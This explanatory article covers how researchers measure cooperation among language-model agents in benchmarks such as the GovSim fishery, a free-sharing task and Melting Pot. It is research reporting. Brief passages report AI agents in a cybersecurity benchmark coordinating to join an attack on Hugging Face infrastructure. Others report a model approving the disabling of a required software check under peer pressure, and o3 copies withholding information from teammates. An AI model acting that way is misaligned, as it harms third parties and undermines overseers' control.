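# Measuring cooperation between AI agents in simulated multi-agent benchmarks

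## What is counted when AI agents are said to cooperate

In a multi-agent benchmark, researchers place several AI agents in a simulated world, such as a fishery, market, card game, kitchen or small town, and score how the agents interact. An agent, in this literature, is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. In most recent work, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the actions. Companies now run agents in teams and among other people's agents, and testing a model alone gives little information about how it behaves with others. Benchmark designers differ widely in what they count as cooperation, so two of them can give the same model opposite scores without either having made an error.

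### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it has no record of earlier rounds unless its input includes one. Turning it into an agent therefore takes extra code, which developers call a scaffold. In a simulation, each round usually begins when the environment sends the agent an observation, such as the number of fish left in a lake and what each neighbour caught last month. The scaffold combines this observation with standing instructions and records from the agent's memory to form the prompt. The model replies in text. The scaffold reads an action out of the reply (catch six tonnes), rejects it if the rules forbid it, and otherwise passes it to the environment. Once the environment has the agents' actions, it computes the payoffs and the new state, the scaffold adds the round to the memory, and the next round begins.

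*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a simulation of this type that is simple enough to serve as a running example. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play twenty rounds. Each agent holds some of 100 pieces of information and always has two open tasks, each of which needs four pieces. On its turn, an agent may ask others for pieces, send pieces, and hand in finished tasks, which pay $10,000 each. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps it too. Every agent has instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

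### Shared goals and mixed motives

In a shared-goal task all agents receive the same score, so any failure comes from poor coordination or lack of skill, and temptation plays no part. In a mixed-motive setting the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the payoff of agent i in such a setting as

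uᵢ = αᵢ · (private payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) · (team payoff),

where αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much weight the agent's own gain carries. At αᵢ = 0 for everyone, the setting becomes a shared-goal task.

A very small conflict of interest can do a lot of harm. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its half. The overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower number, or 2 if they tied. If both pick 7, both get 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the same reasoning applies at every step down, so the only stable outcome is that both pick 0 and get 2. The bonus is large relative to a scale of 7, but the result also holds on a scale with many more levels, where the bonus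 is tiny by comparison.

The simulation by Yadav and colleagues falls between the two types. The instructions set a shared goal, but an agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits itself, so helping other agents neither raises nor lowers that revenue.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

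Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the general conditions for a social dilemma. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for a lone defector and S the sucker's payoff for a lone cooperator. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The condition 2R > T + S means that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 meet all of these conditions and give both motives to defect. With these payoffs, two players who took turns would earn a combined 5 a round, instead of the 6 they would earn by cooperating.

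Cooperation is not good in itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that society generally wants firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms is collusion. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI agents found a way to communicate with one another and then joined an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR attributed the agents' participation partly to an inclination to help their peers.

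### Counting choices and counting outcomes

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that the benchmark's designers label cooperative. The prisoner's dilemma already defines which choice is cooperative. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark built on four social dilemmas, reports that without an institution to support cooperation, the tested models, including GPT-5.2, consistently defected, most often 100% of the time.

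In more complex simulated environments, researchers have to decide what counts as cooperation. Leibo and colleagues studied a game in which two players gather apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Cooperation and defection in this game are matters of degree, and they describe an agent's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions) rather than any single step. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured how often a policy used the beam, and classified it as cooperative below one threshold and defecting above another. Some policies may fall between the thresholds and count as neither. Moving a threshold can change the cooperation rate even if no agent behaves differently.

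Even when actions are clearly cooperative, a cooperation rate does not measure when or why an agent cooperates. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cooperates for several rounds and then exploits the trust it has built when doing so benefits it most. Such an agent may well have a high cooperation rate.

Group outcomes are the main alternative. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can track a group with mixed motives, and proposed four:

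- efficiency, the total reward of all agents per time step
- equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards (late is good, because it means that something was left to collect)
- peace, the average number of agents that no other agent has knocked out of play

In simulations of a shared fishery, researchers also record survival, that is, how long the stock lasts before the agents exhaust it.

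A small calculation shows why one number is not enough to measure cooperation. Three pairs of players repeat the prisoner's dilemma over a large, even number of rounds. In the *synchronised* pair, both players cooperate in one round and both defect in the next. In the *turn-taking* pair, one player defects while the other cooperates, and they swap roles each round. In the *one-sided* pair, one player always cooperates and the other always defects. Group welfare W is the sum of the two players' average payoffs per round. W is 2 under mutual defection and 6 under full cooperation, so (W − 2)/4 rescales it to 0 for mutual defection and 1 for full cooperation.

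| Pair | Cooperation rate | Joint payoff per round (W) | Rescaled welfare | Average payoff of each player | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| Turn-taking | 50% | 5 | 0.75 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 |
| One-sided | 50% | 5 | 0.75 | 0 and 5 | 0.5 |

All three pairs have the same cooperation rate, although the synchronised pair earns a fifth less than the others. Welfare reflects that difference but is the same for the turn-taking pair and the one-sided pair, in which one player gets everything. Reporting the rate for each player would distinguish the one-sided pair (100% and 0%), but the synchronised and turn-taking pairs would still look identical.

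The equality column uses the formula of Perolat and colleagues, E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ), where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. For the one-sided pair, one round's payoffs give 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. This is the lowest value two players can reach, so it means complete inequality. The score also depends on the period measured. The turn-taking pair scores 0.5 over one round but 1 over two.

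Equality on its own also misleads, because two players who always defect are perfectly equal. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports this pattern in pairs of language models playing a repeated dilemma. Equality was high among pairs that defected together, lower where one agent exploited the other, and high again among pairs that cooperated, forming a V when plotted against joint welfare.

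Good outcomes can also result from agents attacking one another. Perolat and colleagues had agents learn by trial and error to harvest apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. These agents too could put one another out of play, for 25 steps at a time. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the stock of apples stayed healthy. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped it, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random. After about 1,500 episodes, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their original level. Peace fell throughout the recovery because the agents had learned to knock each other out, which left fewer harvesters at any one time and gave the apples time to grow back. A researcher who saw only the efficiency curve could easily have concluded that the agents had learned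 restraint.

Researchers still use measures of this kind. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps efficiency and equality as measures and adds how much time agents spend on productive work and how evenly they share the work that benefits everyone. The last measure reveals free riders, whom a measure of reward alone can miss.

### Looking inside the interaction

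Outcome measures describe the group but do not identify which agent helped whom or which messages made a difference. Process measures are meant to capture this, and the free-sharing simulation of Yadav and colleagues has several. Response rate compares the truthful pieces that agents send with the requests they receive. Pipeline efficiency is the share of tasks that agents hand in once they have everything needed. The other measures are the number of messages per finished task and a Gini coefficient over the agents' output.

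These figures distinguish between failures that otherwise look alike. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks. Teams of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, reached 17% of that ceiling, while teams of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. GPT-5-mini reached 39%. With a pipeline efficiency of 95% and a response rate of 45%, its copies could finish tasks but often did not send what others had asked for.

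To test that reading, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the ceiling when code answered every request, but only 15% when code made every request and the model only had to answer. They conclude that o3 could do the work and withheld information. Its private notes are consistent with this, since 39% contained the language of withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence on o3-mini is less clear. Its response rate in ordinary runs was 95%, yet it reached only 17% of the ceiling with automatic requests. Some of that drop may come from the number of requests, since the code asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round. The response rate also counts pieces that nobody requested, which can inflate it.

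When ten copies of one model play together, a failure can be attributed to that model, but in a mixed team any of the agents might be responsible. Wu and colleagues therefore test one model, the focal agent, in a small team where a scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or by going quiet while holding a key fact. They score the model only on tasks it can solve alone when given all the facts. Across the 19 models tested, scores fell by 20 to 47 points when the scripted teammate caused trouble instead of behaving well. Other researchers estimate each agent's causal contribution to a long joint task.

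Process measures need a theory of how a good partner behaves, which outcome measures mostly do not. The negotiation tasks of Wu and colleagues show how much the choice of theory can affect the results. A pushy teammate demands a particular split of some supplies, and a full pass requires the model to reach the best joint deal despite the pressure. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed fully in 14% of runs. When they gave in, the deals they accepted still kept 95% of the best possible joint points on average. The models therefore handle conflict badly by the benchmark's rule, even though they do almost as well as possible on group welfare. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule rewards firmness and report both figures.

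### Asking a judge

Some qualities, such as tact or the sincerity of a promise, are hard to count, so researchers have a judge rate them, usually another language model. *SOTOPIA* (2023), an environment in which agents play characters with private social goals, established this approach. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each conversation on several dimensions, and GPT-4 was a usable substitute for the human raters on some of them, especially on whether a character had achieved its goal.

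GPT-4 became a less reliable stand-in for human raters once developers trained models to score well with it. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 then gave the small model 5.71 out of 10 for achieving its goals and gave agents running on GPT-4 itself 5.89, a gap of 0.18. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25, a gap of nearly a full point. The same problem can arise with newer judges whenever their ratings are also used as a training target.

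Some studies limit what a judge has to assess. Xie and colleagues report three separate scores, using rule-based statistics for an agent's actions and a judge for its stated reasoning and its messages. On their hardest games, GPT-5 pro scored 92 for reasoning and 67 for messages, a gap that a single overall rating would have hidden. They also caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Wu and colleagues use judges only to label individual messages, for example as "complies" or "challenges", and use code to check the final result. Two people who labelled messages without seeing the judges' labels agreed with the judges 82.5% of the time, though the sample was only 40 messages.

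### A model's disposition and a system's behaviour

Each of these scores measures the behaviour of one model inside one scaffold in one environment. A score alone therefore doesn't establish that o3 is uncooperative or Claude Sonnet 4 is helpful by disposition, meaning that the tendency persists across many prompts, memories, partners and payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, proposes in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* to break cooperative behaviour down into an agent's underlying capabilities and propensities, and to treat the infrastructure around the agent separately.

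Yadav and colleagues changed the agents' prompts and memory but kept the models fixed. Adding three plain rules to the prompt (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Removing other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier thoughts from memory more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Teammates can also affect an agent's decisions. In a test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software check in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request.

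Such changes can reorder a ranking. In the original free-sharing simulation, teams of o3 completed 34 tasks and teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62. When the researchers paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of a task's value, teams of o3 completed about 100 tasks and teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about 68.

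## Sharing a renewable resource: the GovSim fishery

In Yadav and colleagues' simulation, an agent lost nothing by helping, but in a shared fishery, an agent has to catch fewer fish to cooperate. An agent that catches more earns more this month, but if all agents do so, the stock collapses and everyone earns less over the year. Economists have long used fisheries and pastures to study this conflict. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of it for language models called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Other researchers have since rerun GovSim and changed its rules.

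### One month on the lake

Five agents, all copies of one model, play fishermen named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. Their lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. The instructions explain the rules, set the price of a ton at $1,000 and give each agent the goal of maximising its own income over many months. They don't encourage either generosity or greed. A run lasts up to 12 months, and every month has the same steps:

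1. Each agent reads the current stock and its own memories, reasons in text and names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, without seeing what the others choose.
2. The simulator removes the fish. If the agents want more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, ton by ton.
3. A scripted mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents talk in a group chat. Nothing they agree on is binding.
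4. Each agent writes down what it wants to remember and draws conclusions for the next month.
5. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock is below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and the run ends.

The stock at the start of month t is h(t). The sustainability threshold f(t) is the largest total catch after which the stock can still grow back to h(t):

f(t) = max{x : 2 · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

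This works out to half the stock. When the lake is full, f(t) is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent. If all five agents catch 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the next month starts with a full lake. Over 12 months the group can catch 600 tons this way.

Now suppose that each agent tries to catch 11 tons every month:

| Month | Stock at start | Group catch | Fish left | Stock after regrowth |
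|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

One extra ton per agent empties the lake in the fourth month. The group ends up with 195 tons instead of 600.

### The metrics

Like Perolat and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues use several measures. With N agents, T = 12 months and rᵢ(t) for agent i's catch in month t, they define:

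- survival time, m = max{t : h(t) > 5}, the last month that begins with a usable stock
- survival rate, the share of runs in which m = 12
- total gain, Rᵢ = Σₜ rᵢ(t), the tons that agent i catches over the whole run
- (in)equality, e, the equality score of Perolat and colleagues applied to the total gains Rᵢ
- over-usage, o = (number of catches with rᵢ(t) > f(t)) / (N · m), the share of catches above the threshold

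They also report efficiency, the group's total catch as a share of the 600 tons it could have taken. In the example above, survival time is 4, each agent's gain is 39 tons (if the agents split the last 30 tons evenly), equality is 1 and efficiency is 32.5%.

The over-usage formula, as printed, compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. In the example, no agent catches more than 11 tons and the group threshold never falls below 15, so over-usage is 0% even though the group depletes the lake. If the formula used each agent's equal share of the threshold, over-usage would be 100%.

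### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs for each. Besides the fishery, they used two other stories with the same mathematics. In one, shepherds share a pasture. In the other, factory owners pollute a river. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best survival rate, 53.3% across the three stories. Only five models survived the full 12 months in any run:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average survival rate |
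|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The averages obscure large differences between stories. Two models never let the fishery collapse, and Claude 3 Opus did best in the sheep-herding story but failed every run of the factory story. Each story was run five times, so a single run changes a score by 20 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to 0%.

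Agents can also score well on survival by fishing too cautiously. GPT-4o kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run but caught only 59% of what it could have. GPT-4-turbo caught 91%.

Many of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month of every run, before the agents had exchanged any messages. For these models, the benchmark measures a single decision made without communication and does not test their ability to negotiate.

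The researchers removed discussion for the four models with the highest survival rates to test its effect. Over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, but survival time fell by only about one month, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109). In the fishery, none of the four models survived for less time without discussion, and Qwen-110B lasted 10.2 months instead of 6.6. Discussion mattered more in the other scenarios. Without it, GPT-4o's survival time in the pollution scenario fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. The evidence that communication prevents overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents collapse, at least in the fishery.

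### "What if everybody did this?"

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the idea in moral philosophy that people should judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that if everyone caught more than a stated number of tons, the stock would shrink the next month. On average, survival time rose by four months and efficiency by 24 percentage points.

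The sentence combines a moral idea with a number, the sustainable catch, which the simulator fills in. GPT-4o's results suggest that the number accounted for much of the sentence's effect. Its agents already preserved the lake without the sentence, but with it they caught more, and efficiency rose from 59% to 98%. Cautious agents would be expected to catch more once they learned exactly how much they could safely take, whereas a purely moral appeal for restraint would hardly have that effect. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Reproducibility Study*, where explicit numerical guidance in GovSim consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts.

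### Repeating the study

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) reran the fishery with eight of the original models, three times per condition. As in the original study, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fishery for all 12 months, while it collapsed within two months under GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models. The universalisation sentence again helped, raising GPT-3.5's survival from 1 month to 12, but it made no difference for the two Llama-2 models. Among the models new to the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 reached 99.5% efficiency without the sentence, while GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly with it but emptied the lake at once without it.

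The original over-usage scores did not reproduce. Llama-3-70B scored 39% in the original fishery and 100% in the rerun. The gain and equality figures show that the GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake, and Curvo and colleagues report 100% over-usage for them. The five Llama-2-70B agents in the original study also took 20 tons each and emptied the lake, but they scored 60%. The printed formula gives 0% in both cases. Over-usage figures from different GovSim studies are therefore comparable only if the code is known to be the same.

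Curvo and colleagues also had different models fish the same lake. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the fish stock survived every run. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, the others objected, and it cut its catch. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in only one run in three, and with three, it collapsed in the first month every time. The effect also depended on which model did the persuading. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the fish stock in every run, but four of them with one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average.

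### Electing a leader

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the fishery. At the start of each of six cycles, four candidates propose a policy and the other agents vote. The prompts give the candidates different characters, from altruistic to competitive. The winner's policy guides the discussion, but each agent still chooses its own catch. Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer.

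This lake is harder than the original. Most runs have eight agents, so the sustainable catch in a full lake averages 6.25 tons each, and the stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. Without a leader, GPT-4o lasted only 1.9 cycles and caught 118 tons. If eight agents each took 10 tons, the right amount for a group of five, they would catch 80 tons in the first cycle and, with average regrowth, the remaining 40 in the second, for a total of 120. GPT-4o's groups may therefore have failed because they kept to the familiar 10 tons each, which was too much for eight agents, although the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

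GPT-4o groups told to be truthful caught more fish under a permanent prosocial leader, one prompted to care about the whole group's reward, than under elected leaders (221 tons versus 179). Under a permanent competitive leader, the catch was only 101 tons and the lake collapsed after about one cycle. Elected leaders beat the average permanent leader largely because that average includes the competitive one. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates, so elections protected groups from bad leaders. Elections also made catches less equal, because the losing candidates kept fishing according to their characters.

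### Laws that the simulator enforces

Nothing enforces an agreement that agents make in the group chat. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents can write laws as short Python programs. The simulator tests each law on a copy of the world, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move fish between agents' accounts or expel a member. A catch cap limits an agent's possible actions, much as a graph of permitted actions does in other benchmarks.

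Rehm also required every agent to have 7 tons of fish a round, and an agent starves if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. The main measure is the share of runs that last 12 rounds with nobody starving. The results below come from the version with plenty of fish, with five runs per model and condition. Rehm counted "overfished rounds", in which the group took more than half the lake's capacity, because the original over-usage formula registered almost nothing.

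| Model | Survived, nobody starved (no laws) | Rounds lasted (no laws) | Overfished rounds (no laws) | Survived, nobody starved (with laws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 10.0 | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 12.0 | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 11.8 | 7% | 100% |
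| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 8.4 | 23% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 12.0 | 0% | 0% |

These are the newest models in any of the GovSim studies covered here, but they don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Their scores also aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the 7-ton requirement gives agents a target. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents caught exactly 7 tons each, round after round, which kept everyone alive but used only 70% of the sustainable catch.

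Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 both score 0% without laws, for opposite reasons. Haiku's agents overfished every round, and their lake soon collapsed. Mistral Large's agents never overfished, and their lake lasted all 12 rounds, which would be a perfect score on the original survival metric. But on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end.

Laws raised the average from 52.5% to 75.0%, and Haiku accounts for 10 of those 22.5 percentage points. The gain is uncertain because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made.

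When the lake could no longer feed five agents, laws raised average survival only from 0% to 2.5%. A group could still survive by expelling members early, and agents often proposed this, but they nearly always voted it down. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and put it to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Voters generally understood the delayed version, since two-thirds mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. Under scarcity, extra reasoning before proposals and decisions raised survival to 27.5%, and so did a shared reserve of 100 tons. The groups that survived with extra reasoning expelled members, while nearly all those that survived with the reserve kept all five.

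### Friends, rivals and hidden payoffs

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules unchanged but used prompts to describe each relationship between agents as positive or negative in one of three respects: attitude, trust or influence. For four models, the study compared groups of three agents whose relationships were all positive with groups whose relationships were all negative. The positive groups managed the lake clearly better, on a combined score, in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

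Telling agents that their relationships were positive did not reliably raise the score compared with saying nothing about relationships. GPT-4.1's score in groups of five hardly changed, Llama-3.3-70B's often rose, and the other two models' scores rose in some comparisons and fell in others. Telling agents that their relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. A neutral relationship gives an agent no reason to overfish, so some of the effect must come from the extra text itself, perhaps because it draws attention away from the lake and toward the group's social life.

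Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, object to a feature that all these versions share, which is that the prompt explains how catches lead to payoffs. A model may have met similar games in its training text and simply recall the cooperative answer. In their simulation, agents choose how much effort to put into fishing and have to learn the consequences from experience. An agent's catch is its effort times the stock times a fixed efficiency. If R⁺ is the stock left after fishing, K the lake's capacity and r the growth rate, the next stock is

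R⁺ + r · R⁺ · (1 − R⁺/K).

In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, the fish stock grows fastest when the lake is half full and more slowly as the lake fills up, so the best catch is harder to work out than in GovSim. Agents also see how well others are doing, can give up some of their own gains to punish one another, and vote each round on a rule written in plain language. Gupta and colleagues first checked the design with simple programmed agents, which cooperated less over time once punishment was switched off, as people do in experiments. They then found that language models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms.

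### Poor foresight or selfishness?

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most models fail because they can't predict the long-term effects of greedy actions on the group. If so, giving the agents a better forecast of those effects should help, but it would do little if they already understand the effects and put their own income first.

The researchers gave each model four short tests and compared the scores with survival time. In one test, models had to calculate the sustainable catch without being told that everyone fishes equally, and their scores explained 82% of the variation in survival time between models. Scores on choosing a sustainable catch explained 92%, but that test requires almost the same decision as the first month of the game, so a selfish model would fail it just as a short-sighted one would. The other correlations are also weak evidence, because stronger models tend to do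 better at most tasks, including arithmetic.

The differences between the three stories are more informative. GPT-4o's survival rate was 100% with fish and 20% with sheep, although the incentives were identical. Selfishness alone should not explain this gap, since a selfish agent should behave the same way in both stories. Piatti and colleagues think the other stories may be harder because they involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of one. Familiarity could also explain the gap, since overfishing is a well-known problem and a model might recall the right behaviour instead of working it out.

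But inability to calculate can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3-70B found the sustainable catch in the fishery 100% of the time when told to assume equal catches, and 76% of the time without that hint, but when asked simply how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time. When the universalisation sentence supplied the number, the model survived all 12 months in the fishery, but in the pasture it still collapsed in the first month.

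Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents must remove it. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but most of the models that had failed on the lake, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, kept the house liveable for 12 months. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models are more averse to losses than attracted by gains, and note that agents discussed taking turns, as housemates do with chores. A simpler possible explanation is that these models tend to name large numbers, which means taking too many fish on the lake but removing more rubbish in the house. Such a model would fail the first test and pass the second regardless of its goals or foresight.

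A selfish agent with good foresight would take slightly more than its share but leave enough fish for the stock to recover, which is not what the failing models did. Suppose that four agents catch 10 tons a month and the fifth cares only about its own catch. If the fifth empties the lake in the first month, it gets about 60 tons and nothing afterwards. If it also catches 10 tons a month, it gets 120 over the year. It can gain a little more by overfishing slightly. If it takes 11 tons once, the stock regrows to 98, and the group has to catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50 to refill the lake. If they share the reduction equally, each agent catches 0.4 tons less, so the fifth agent gains 0.6 tons overall and the others lose 1.6 between them.

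An agent that expects the others to empty the lake has nothing to gain by holding back. Agents choose their first catch before they talk, so distrust could also cause an early collapse, even if none of them is short-sighted or especially greedy.

Other experiments do show that selfish motives can destroy a shared resource. Faulkner and colleagues got opposite outcomes from GPT-4o by changing only the permanent leader's character. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a stable group of four GPT-4o agents and told it to make money without caring whether any fish remained. The fishery survived every run, partly because the others could persuade the newcomer to catch less, but the pasture and the river collapsed every time. In these experiments the selfishness came from the prompt, so they don't show that selfishness causes the collapses among agents with ordinary instructions.

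A cleaner test would give one agent the whole lake. With nobody to exploit or distrust, an agent that still emptied it in the first month would be showing poor foresight, or at least failing to apply what it knows. A fuller experiment would keep five agents and separately vary whether they see a neutral forecast of next month's stock for each possible catch and whether they keep their own income or split the total equally. If poor foresight causes the collapse, the forecast should prevent it even when each agent keeps its own income. If selfishness or distrust causes it, splitting the income should prevent it even without a forecast.

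None of these studies ran either experiment. The universalisation prompt changes the information but also warns about what everyone should avoid. The studies of leaders and relationships change the motives without including the forecast. Piatti and colleagues came closest when they asked models for a single catch with no discussion, but the prompt still described four other fishermen on the lake.

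## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

In most GovSim runs, all five fishermen are copies of one model. Copies reason alike, so they can do well together even if none of them could cope with a partner that behaves differently. In Curvo and colleagues' rerun, one GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to ruin a lake that GPT-4-turbo agents had sustained among themselves. An unfamiliar partner can cause trouble by exploiting agents that cooperate, or by following different conventions even if it has the same goals.

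### A signal that only a copy understands

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game called Cat & Dog to isolate the problem of conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. The two share all points. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and collect 1 point. Otherwise, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game and collects 0.5.

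A pair that has practised together can settle on "light on means cat" and score 10 every time. Another pair can settle on "light on means dog" and also score 10. But if Alice comes from one pair and Bob from the other, every guess is wrong and they score −10. Removing the wall gives 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner. If p is the probability that a stranger uses the same code and acts on the signal, signalling earns on average

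10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Neither code is more natural than the other, so p is about 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average.

Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, where independently developed agents have to work together without having practised together or communicated beforehand. The usual test compares an agent's score when paired with a copy of itself (self-play) to its score when paired with an agent from a separate training run or a different developer (cross-play). In Cat & Dog, the signallers score 10 in self-play and about 0 in cross-play, while an Alice who removes the wall scores 5 in both.

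### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a test suite from the AI company DeepMind, applies the same idea to larger games, most of them with mixed motives. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. A substrate is the physical part of a simulated world, such as its map, objects and rules. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population of partners whose behaviour the designers fixed in advance. Developers can train the focal agents (the ones under test) on the substrate for as long as they like, so a low score is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar map. The focal agents meet the background population only in the test.

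In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. This mode usually tests whether the focal agents maintain the cooperation they have developed among themselves when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and the test is often whether a focal agent can recognise and follow the local customs.

Cleanup is one of the suite's social dilemmas. Seven players share a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. At each step, every player sees the part of the map around it and then moves, turns or fires a beam, which can remove dirt. Eating an apple earns 1 point and cleaning earns nothing. Each player earns more by eating while others clean, but if nobody cleans, the apples stop growing.

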